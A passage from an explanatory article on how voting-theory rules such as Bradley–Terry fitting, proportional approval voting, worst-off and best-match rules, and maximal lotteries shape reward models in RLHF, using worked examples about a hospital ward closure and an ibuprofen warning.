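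Zhao and colleagues say that preference data is inexpensive, easy to collect at scale, and able to reward subtle improvements. Comparing two answers takes far less effort than writing one, and a trained reward model can score responses to prompts that no annotator has seen. But each comparison carries less information than a written answer, because it has only two possible outcomes, while a writer can choose five of the nine facts about the ward in 126 ways.

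### When everyone agrees

If everyone prefers one response to another, the reward should rank them the same way. Voting theorists call this requirement unanimity or Pareto optimality. A Borda count always meets it, and so does the Bradley–Terry fit when each response's score can be set independently. A real reward model can't set scores independently, because it computes them all from the same parameters, so changing one score changes others.

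*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies reward models that score a response by a weighted sum of its numerical features. It proves that the model that best fits people's comparisons can violate unanimity, giving one response a higher reward than another that everyone prefers. The result covers Bradley–Terry and a broad family of similar methods.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the failure with an example that needs only one person. Suppose this person judges responses by their detail and clarity, giving detail a weight of 0.2 and clarity a weight of 1. Response X has 1 unit more detail than response Y. Response Z has 0.05 units less detail than Y and 0.05 units more clarity. To this person, X is worth 0.20 more than Y and Z is worth 0.04 more than Y, so the ranking is X, Z,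 Y.

Now suppose the squares of the reward model's two weights must add up to 1. The loss depends mostly on the two comparisons with X, where the difference in detail is large. A larger weight on detail leaves a smaller one for clarity, so the best fit gives detail a weight of almost exactly 1 and clarity a weight of about 0.02, which ranks Z below Y.

When several people give preferences, their disagreement creates a similar limit without anyone imposing it. A large score difference on a disputed pair increases the loss for people who preferred the lower-scored option, so fitting the scores keeps these differences small. Balancing the disputed pairs in this way can put a pair that everyone agrees on in the wrong order.

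Unanimity can still fail with more flexible reward models. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree and for simple neural networks of any fixed width of at least two, with suitable limits on the size of their parameters. They also show that, under certain assumptions, weighted-sum models satisfy unanimity if the comparisons cover all directions of difference evenly and the differences are equally large. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead proposes a different algorithm, which violates unanimity and majority preferences less often than the standard fit does.

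These proofs construct cases where the method fails, but they don't show how often it fails in practice. Halpern and colleagues also note that perfect agreement is rare. Still, because the method can go against a preference everyone shares, it offers no guarantee to a minority.

Greater flexibility can also expose cycles in people's preferences. Suppose two thirds of people prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. To match these figures, a reward model would have to score X 0.69 above Y, Y 0.69 above Z, and Z 0.69 above X, which is impossible. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that a reward model that makes finer distinctions between responses loses less information but can expose more of these cycles. In the paper's experiments, a model of intermediate detail often fitted best. Pyramid totals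 can't form a cycle because each text has a fixed number of points, but people comparing texts by coverage could still produce one.

### Divided, indifferent or inconsistent?

Suppose 100 people each make one comparison between a budget text and a patient text, and the result is 50–50. Half might strongly prefer one text and half the other, everyone might have no preference and pick at random because they had to answer, or each person's preference might change from day to day. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous single choices can't distinguish these populations, however many people take part. Asking the same people again and letting them say they have no preference can distinguish them.

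| Population | Share choosing the budget text | Same person changes their answer when asked again | Share with no preference, if allowed to say so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firm camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| No preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Inconsistent choices | 50% | 50% | 0% |

They also measure lasting disagreement by taking how often two different people disagree and subtracting how often one person disagrees with themselves. This gives 50% − 0% = 50% for the two firm camps and 50% − 50% = 0% for the other two populations. They tested these results only on synthetic data. The calculation also assumes that a person's repeated answers are independent, so someone who repeats an answer from memory would look more decided than they are.

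The right response depends on whether people form two firm camps, which may need different answers, or are indifferent and will accept either. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) similarly concludes that most practical methods can't use anonymous comparisons to estimate how much people's preferences vary, but can if they have pairs of comparisons by the same person. Halpern and colleagues report that, in some models of voting, two comparisons per person are enough to identify all the types of voter.

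A reference contains many linked judgments from one person. The two people who listed the distance to the nearest ward also listed the waiting times, the March deadline and the lost treatments, which suggests a shared view of what matters. Five unrelated votes on single facts couldn't reveal that pattern. But one reference per person doesn't show whether each person would make the same choices next week.

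However, pyramid scoring discards these links when it counts the facts. Suppose the five writers had mixed the two kinds of content:

| Writer | Facts listed |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, p, q, r, u |
| 2 | a, p, q, s, v |
| 3 | a, p, r, s, w |
| 4 | a, q, r, t, w |
| 5 | a, s, t, u, v |

The closure still has a weight of 5, each budget fact 3 and each patient fact 2, so every text gets the same score as before. But now every writer finds at least two of their own facts in the budget text, and three of them find four. Telling this mixed group from the divided one requires the references, because both groups produce the same weights.

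### Do reward models notice split preferences?

*Diverging Preferences* tested this on two datasets of real requests to chatbots. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs of responses with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five. Excluding cases with only ties or slight preferences, annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs.

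Much of this disagreement was about style. In the samples the researchers sorted by hand, the amount of detail played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of those in HelpSteer2, and format in 20% and 32%, with some disagreements having several causes. A pyramid ignores format altogether, but annotators who prefer different responses may be disagreeing about format rather than about which facts matter.

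The researchers then tested whether reward models could tell divided pairs from pairs on which people agreed. The table gives the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen divided pair as more divided than a randomly chosen pair on which people agreed, so guessing would score 0.5. All four models started from the same eight-billion-parameter language model.

| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
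|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, trained on majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, trained on every annotator's label | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Average and variance for each response | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Probabilities of ratings from 1 to 5 | – | 0.648 |

The Bradley–Terry models did slightly worse than guessing, even when they trained on every annotator's label. One likely reason is that they give each response a single score, so they can represent a split only by giving the two responses similar scores, as they also do when the responses are equally good. The models that predicted a range did better without losing much accuracy in predicting which response people preferred, though 0.65 is still far from reliable.

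Language models acting as judges had a similar problem. On MultiPref, a judge picked a winner about as often when people were divided (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%). It picked a winner in only 42.6% of the pairs that most people called a tie, so it could identify some ties.

More recent work also keeps more of the disagreement. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains on the share of annotators who chose each response, so a 60–40 split isn't treated as a clear win. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes models that can predict several peaks in the scores people would give, as one would expect if people fell into distinct camps. They predicted multiple peaks more often on examples where people disagreed more.

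A developer who knows that annotators disagree about a pair of responses still can't tell from that what they disagree about. One annotator may want the facts about the patient, while another just dislikes bullet points. With references, the developer can at least see which facts each person chose to include.

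## Which rules keep minority judgments in the reward, and at what cost?

A reference shows which facts one person chose, so a developer can measure a response's coverage of each reference separately and then decide how to combine the results. A pyramid adds them up. Several other rules would lead a model to mention the patients when a ward closes. All of these rules reduce the majority's influence on the reward, and most also give more influence to writers who are careless or who plan their references to gain it. None of them shows when a fact that only one person thought of matters a great deal.

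### Four rules for the hospital ward

Proportional approval voting, which the Danish polymath Thorvald Thiele proposed in 1895, gives less credit for each further fact from the same person's list. The first fact earns 1 point, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. As a reward, it would be

R(y) = Σᵣ (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/kᵣ)

where kᵣ is the response's coverage of reference r. Two simpler rules use only one reference for each response. The worst-off rule takes the lowest coverage of any reference, and the best-match rule takes the highest.

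In the hospital ward example, three people listed the closure (a) and four budget facts (p, q, r and s), and two listed the closure and four patient facts (t, u, v and w).

| Facts in the text | Pyramid total | Proportional approval voting | Worst-off | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, p, q, r, s | 17 | 8.85 | 1 | 5 |
| a, p, q, r, t | 16 | 9.25 | 2 | 4 |
| a, p, q, t, u | 15 | 9.17 | 3 | 3 |
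| a, p, t, u, v | 14 | 8.67 | 2 | 4 |
| a, t, u, v, w | 13 | 7.57 | 1 | 5 |

**Proportional approval voting** gives the highest score to the text with one patient fact. Replacing the fourth budget fact with a patient fact subtracts 1/5 of a point for each of the three budget writers, 0.60 in total, and adds 1/2 for each of the two patient writers, 1.00 in total. A second swap would subtract 0.75 and add only 0.67. The rule assumes that each group has a claim to a share of the text that matches its size. Aziz and colleagues prove that, among rules that give a fixed credit for each successive candidate, only the series 1, 1/2, 1/3, … always satisfies extended justified representation.

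A developer could still prefer a series in which each further fact counts half as much as the one before (1, 1/2, 1/4, …). The text with two patient facts then beats the text with one by 8.75 to 8.625. Nash welfare, which multiplies the five coverages, gives 256 for the text with one patient fact, 243 for the text with two and 125 for the text with none. The choice between one and two patient facts is therefore close, and a judge model's mistakes could easily decide it.

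A reward based on Thiele's rule only has to score responses that a model has already written, so it avoids the computationally hard problem of finding the best committee. The judge checks the same content units as it would for a pyramid, so the rule adds only a little arithmetic.

Unlike a pyramid score, a text's score under proportional approval voting also depends on which facts the same person chose together. Suppose the five writers had mixed the two kinds of content, as in the earlier example, so that each finds at least two of their own facts in the budget text. The pyramid weights stay the same, but the budget text now scores 9.58 under proportional approval voting, more than any other text of five facts. The highest-scoring text includes a patient fact when the writers form two camps, but not when they are mixed, because the budget text then covers some of every writer's facts.

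Diminishing credit also works better with a length penalty. Under a weighted rubric, a small change in the penalty can remove all four patient facts at once. With diminishing credit, the closure adds 5 points. After that, successive budget facts add 1.5, 1, 0.75 and 0.6 points, and successive patient facts add 1, 0.67, 0.5 and 0.4. As the penalty rises, the text loses facts of both kinds in turn. The last patient fact disappears only when the penalty exceeds 1 point per fact, when only one budget fact is left.

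**The worst-off rule** favors the even mixture, in which everyone finds three of their five facts. It fits the view that nobody should do badly, however few people share their priorities. But the score depends only on the person with the lowest coverage. A text with only a, p and t scores 2, and adding two more budget facts, q and r, leaves the score at 2 even though three people wanted them.

**The best-match rule** gives full marks to a text from either camp and the lowest score in the table to the even mixture. If a model writes two budget texts, one patient text and one even mixture, the rewards are 5, 5, 5 and 3. GRPO turns these into advantages of +0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for the mixture. The rule makes sense if the two kinds of answer suit different readers and a mixture suits neither, but less sense for a single article that everyone will read.

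The best-match rule doesn't keep a model writing both kinds of text either. If the model already writes mostly budget texts, the reward doesn't push it to write more patient texts. Halpern and colleagues describe a related problem called preference collapse, in which strong optimization narrows a model to a few responses even when the reward supports a wider range.

### A separate reward for each group

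A developer with many annotators can apply the worst-off rule to groups instead of individuals. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) does this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using pairwise preferences. The method starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts that person's choices. It then refits each model to its own annotators' choices and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. When training the language model, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward at each step and updates the model to raise that reward.

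In a small test with film reviews, 80% of the simulated preferences favored positive reviews and 20% favored short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive reviews that were too long. Training on two rewards produced reviews that were both positive and short.

A larger test used a seven-billion-parameter model and had GPT-4 simulate the annotators. The table shows how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices correctly, and how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained model's answers over the original model's.

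| Training | Prediction, majority | Prediction, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, groups of equal size | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Single reward, 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| Single reward, 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| Two rewards, worst-off group first | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

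Even with a majority of only two to one, the single reward model predicted the minority's choices slightly worse than chance. The two-reward method gave the minority much better results without hurting the majority. But the win rates come from only 50 prompts, so each could easily be off by several points. Chakraborty and colleagues describe learning the two rewards from an evenly split set of annotators, so the fairest comparison is with the first row, where the minority gains 8 points, rather than the 10-to-1 row, where it gains 15.

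*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that the max-min method serves a minority worse as the minority's share of the data shrinks. It instead learns the values that all groups share from the whole dataset, and uses each group's own annotations only for what is particular to that group. *MPO* (2025) notes that balancing competing rewards can make training unstable, and that fitting several reward models and then running reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) concludes that a single averaged reward disadvantages minorities, but it used controlled data with fixed groups.

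For the ward, a worst-off rule gives the even mixture when applied to groups, just as it does for individuals. It would give the same result if 98 people had listed the budget and only two had listed the patients. Some developers will see this as the point of the rule, but it means that whoever defines the groups largely determines the result. Splitting the budget writers into those interested in staff costs and those interested in the building could change the result without anyone changing their opinion.

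Finding groups from data also requires several judgments from each person. Five references for one prompt can't show whether an unusual list comes from a small group with shared priorities or from one writer's careless work.

### Different answers for different readers

A developer can also use several reward functions instead of one compromise text. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) fits a small, weighted set of reward functions so that the split among them matches the split among people. If 60% of people prefer the budget text to the patient text, reward functions with 60% of the total weight should score the budget text higher. This method doesn't require sorting people into groups first. The paper also proves a limit on outliers, meaning reward functions that disagree with people much more than the best single reward function does.

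Suppose a developer trains one model for the budget writers and another for the patient writers, then uses the first to answer 60% of requests and the second to answer the other 40%. On average, a budget writer finds 3.4 of their five facts and a patient writer finds 2.6. The total coverage is 15.4, slightly more than the 15 for the even mixture. But each reader sees only one answer, and a reader who cares about the patients has a 60% chance of learning nothing about them.

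Matching the answer to the reader would give everyone all five of their facts, but the system would need to know what each reader wants. Halpern and colleagues also warn that personalization can narrow what people read and reinforce the views they already hold. Someone who usually reads about public spending might never learn that the patients have to move by March, even if a relative is one of them. Showing both texts avoids this but takes almost twice the space.

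### Maximal lotteries follow a stable majority

A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over responses, chosen so that people prefer a response drawn from it to one drawn from any other distribution at least half the time.

Nash learning from human feedback trains a model toward such a lottery. It estimates how often people would prefer one response to another, rather than giving each response a single score. The language model trains against versions of itself to find a mixture of responses that no opponent can beat on average.

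Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, compared training toward a lottery with standard preference training, using a two-billion-parameter model that had to name a favorite color. They simulated 2,048 comparisons for each population. In one population, majorities preferred red to green, green to blue, and blue to red. The model trained toward a lottery named each color about a third of the time. The model given standard preference training settled on green, although nothing in the data favored it.

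A maximal lottery protects minorities only when majority preferences form a cycle. In the ward example, three of the five writers prefer the budget text to every other text of five facts, so the lottery gives it a probability of 1, and the patients are never mentioned. Halpern and colleagues confirm that a response gets a probability of 1 whenever it beats every other response by a majority.

In some cases a lottery serves a minority worse than standard training does. In another of the simulated populations, two people in five rank the colors red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. If each person gives a color one point for every color they rank below it, red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. Standard training chose red, which nobody ranks last. The lottery method chose blue, the first choice of three people and the last choice of the other two. Maura-Rivero and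 colleagues count this as a success because the majority gets its first choice. Standard training chose red only when green was an option, and without green it chose blue as well.

Even in a cycle, the probabilities don't match the sizes of the groups. Suppose 20% of people rank three texts in the order X, Y, Z, 40% rank them Y, Z, X, and 40% rank them Z, X, Y. The maximal lottery chooses X 20% of the time, Y 60% and Z 20%. It chooses Y three times as often as Z, although each is the favorite of 40% of people.

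### What representation costs with real opinions

Researchers have tested the voting rules more on collections of opinions than on rewards. In *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025) study how to choose the comments at the top of an online discussion. In their example, 60 people approve ten comments and another 40 approve ten different ones. Choosing the ten comments with the most approvals would select only those approved by the larger group, whereas a proportional selection would have six approved by the larger group and four by the smaller.

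The price of justified representation is the highest possible score divided by the highest score among selections that meet the standard. In the example, the majority's ten comments score 600 approvals. Justified representation requires only one comment from the minority's list, which lowers the score to 580, for a price of 1.03. The full six-to-four split scores 520, so its price by the same measure would be 1.15.

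In the worst case, the price can equal the number of places, or have no limit if the score ignores what people approve. But if people fall into g groups, and the members of each group all approve at least one comment in common, the price is at most k/(k − g) for k places. With two groups and ten places, that limit is 1.25. In the ward example, the price is 1 because everyone chose the closure. The stricter standards that require a patient fact have a price of 17/16, or about 1.06.

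Revel and colleagues tested the constraint on ten questions about campus protests. The data came from two sessions of about 300 people each on Remesh, a platform where participants write opinions and vote on each other's. For each question, an algorithm chose eight comments. It first added comments that appealed to people who approved of none of those already chosen. Once no large group was left out, it filled the remaining places by score.

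| What the score rewards | People with no comment they approve, without the constraint | With the constraint | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of approvals | 18% | 5% | 1.05 |
| Lowest approval rate among left, center and right | 15% | 4% | 1.06 |
| A text classifier's rating for qualities such as respect and reasoning | 4% | 2% | 1.18 |

The price of 1.18 is misleading. The classifier's top eight comments already met the standard on every question, so representation itself required no loss there. The loss came from the algorithm, which chose its first comments by approval even when this was unnecessary.

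These results are encouraging because the first score in the table is the same count that a pyramid uses. However, each participant voted on only a few comments, and software inferred the rest of their approvals.

*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* compared more methods on six Remesh questions, each with between 105 and 307 participants. On the two most divisive questions, choosing the opinions with the most approvals left about as many people unrepresented as choosing at random, or more. For selections of two or three opinions, the best method assigned about the same number of people to each chosen opinion and avoided near-duplicates. No method did best on everything, and for somewhat larger selections, simply choosing varied opinions sometimes represented more people than the methods based on justified representation.

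### Dividing the words among people

Choosing from existing comments can't produce a statement that several people would support but nobody wrote. In 2024, Fish and colleagues proposed having a language model write new statements and using voting theory to decide which ones to keep. In a pilot with hundreds of participants, their method produced five statements about how far chatbots should adapt to their users.

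*Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) adds a limit on the total number of words. If n people share B words, a statement of c words needs about cn/B supporters. In the ward example, five people share 100 words, or 20 each, so the two patient writers together have enough for a 40-word statement.

The program PROSE first looks for statements that people would strongly support. GPT-4o writes candidates for people who don't yet have a statement and predicts how much each person would like them. If the most popular candidate has the number of supporters required for its length, PROSE keeps it and removes the supporters counted toward that number. If not, PROSE tries longer statements before accepting weaker support.

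Boehmer and colleagues tested PROSE on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on 41 people's comments about how to improve Bowling Green, Kentucky, with a limit of about 160 words. The table gives the average rating, from 1 to 6, that people would give their assigned statement. The percentage is the share of sampled alternative statements that a large enough group would have clearly preferred, so lower is better.

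| Method | Birth control, balanced ratings | Birth control, mostly extreme ratings | Obesity drug | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42 (19%) | 3.87 (14%) | 3.39 (10%) | 3.54 (5%) |
| Group similar people, then write for each group | 3.14 (30%) | 3.28 (23%) | 3.02 (17%) | 2.79 (37%) |
| One prompt containing everyone's text | 2.76 (65%) | 3.10 (36%) | 2.75 (39%) | 3.06 (13%) |
| One prompt with only the topic | 2.58 (68%) | 2.77 (41%) | 3.15 (19%) | 2.54 (32%) |

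PROSE did best on all four datasets, and a single prompt asking a model for a proportional summary did much worse. But the ratings are also GPT-4o's predictions, made with a different and more expensive prompt, and nobody asked the people themselves. On the obesity drug, a prompt that included none of the reviews came fairly close to PROSE, so some of the apparent representation may come from the model's general knowledge of what people say about such drugs.

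A developer could train with this method by using PROSE to write a reference for each prompt, or by rewarding a response for giving each view its share of the words. Either option would take a lot of compute, because PROSE calls a language model many times for each set of opinions.

### Combining opinions before writing

*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* also separates choosing the content from writing the summary. A language model reads each review of a film and records whether the critic liked each of seven aspects, such as the plot and the performances. A formula then finds the set of verdicts that disagrees least with the critics as a group, and averages the results if several sets tie. A language model then writes a summary from the merged verdicts.

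GPT-4.1 rated the summaries from 1 to 10 on how clearly they showed disagreement between critics. Summaries from a three-billion-parameter Llama model scored 1.18 when the model combined the reviews while writing and 6.42 when the verdicts were merged beforehand. The gain was small for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, from 6.36 to 6.71, and a four-billion-parameter Qwen model didn't improve. So merging beforehand mainly helped models that were bad at combining reviews. The researchers also read summaries of 50 films and found that merging beforehand suppressed fewer minority views.

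The benefit seems to come more from combining the opinions before writing than from the formula used to combine them. With no other constraints, a formula that minimizes total disagreement picks the majority's verdict on each aspect. If three critics liked the plot and two didn't, it picks "good" because that disagrees with fewer people. For the ward, if leaving out a fact counts as a vote against it, this formula would keep the closure and budget facts and drop everything about the patients. Minimizing the largest disagreement with any one person would instead choose the even mixture for a text of five facts. A developer who combines opinions before writing can at least see and change this choice.

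### What a careless or calculating writer gains

Rules that protect unusual lists also protect lists that are unusual because the writer made a mistake. The table uses the earlier example of the writer who opened the wrong file and listed five facts about a school, while the other four writers agreed on five facts about the hospital.

| School facts in a text of five | Pyramid total | Proportional approval voting | Worst-off | Best match |
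|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 9.13 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 17 | 9.33 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 14 | 8.83 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.28 | 0 | 5 |

Only the pyramid clearly favors the correct text. Proportional approval voting adds one fact about the school to a report on the hospital, and the worst-off rule adds at least two. The best-match rule gives the top score to a text that never mentions the hospital. A developer who replaces the pyramid with any of these rules therefore has to check the references first.

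Writers who understand the scoring can also exploit it. Suppose the two patient writers leave out the closure because they expect the other three to include it. Under proportional approval voting, they then seem to have less of what they want, so the text with two patient facts scores 8.50 and the text with one scores 8.25. Hiding a preference gets them an extra fact, though the same tactic would gain them nothing under a pyramid. It also puts the closure at risk. With only three supporters, the closure counts no more than a budget fact, and a text with three budget facts, two patient facts and no closure also scores 8.50.

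Even with honest references, a text of five facts can satisfy at most 17 of the 25 choices that the five writers made. The choice of rule determines whose choices are left out, and spreading these losses more evenly among the writers makes the total larger.

### Balance on questions of fact

Giving each view its share of the text makes sense when people disagree about what matters, but not when they disagree about what is true. Proportional approval voting favors the text that includes t, the distance to the nearest similar ward. All the scores would stay the same even if both patient writers had that distance wrong.

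Boehmer and colleagues argue that if nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite, a summary that gives both the same space is misleading. Their method would give the majority nine tenths of the space and the minority one tenth. That split fairly represents what the ten people think, but on a factual question, such as whether antibiotics cure colds, even a tenth of the answer is too much for the wrong view, which may be the majority's.

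It is safer to check each content unit against the source or other evidence before counting, and to apply proportional rules only to the units that pass. When the evidence is unsettled, the answer can include a statement to that effect, which a developer can also check.

### A separate check for rare but critical facts

In the ibuprofen example, four doctors warned about aspirin and a kidney specialist warned about kidney disease instead. Proportional approval voting gives 11.22 to the five-fact answer with the aspirin warning and 10.62 to the one with the kidney warning. The worst-off and best-match rules score the two answers equally. So proportional approval voting keeps a fact about a school but not a specialist's warning, because it gives more weight to writers who have little in common with the others, whether or not they are right.

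Varying the selection doesn't solve this either. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* notes that representation rules can ignore a new idea that few people support. It measures this by finding the opinion whose approvers are least similar to those of any selected opinion. This measure could help find facts that deserve a second look, but it would be as likely to flag the school as the kidneys.

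A developer therefore needs a separate step that doesn't count supporters. Reviewers with relevant expertise could check every unit in the references, including those with a weight of 1, and ask whether it is true and whether leaving it out could seriously harm some readers. One well-supported reason should be enough to keep a unit, because the specialist could lose again if the reviewers voted.

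The reward can then subtract a penalty for each critical fact that a response leaves out. The aspirin answer has a pyramid score of 1.00 and the kidney answer 0.88. A penalty of 0.20 for omitting the kidney warning lowers the aspirin answer to 0.80, which puts the kidney answer ahead. If the reviewers consider both warnings critical, the best answer includes both and drops a less important fact, such as the advice to take ibuprofen with food. That answer scores 0.83, above the aspirin answer's 0.80.

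The penalty works only if the model sometimes mentions kidneys. If no response to a prompt mentions them, all the responses lose the same amount, so the penalty gives GRPO no signal for training the model to start. The developer may first have to train the model on a few written examples that include the warning.

The reviewers can also miss dangers. A small set of references may not mention kidney disease, so the reviewers should also check medical guidelines and reports of past harm. They may also flag too much. If they mark six facts as critical and the answer has room for only five, the developer has to allow a longer answer or ask the reviewers to rank the dangers.
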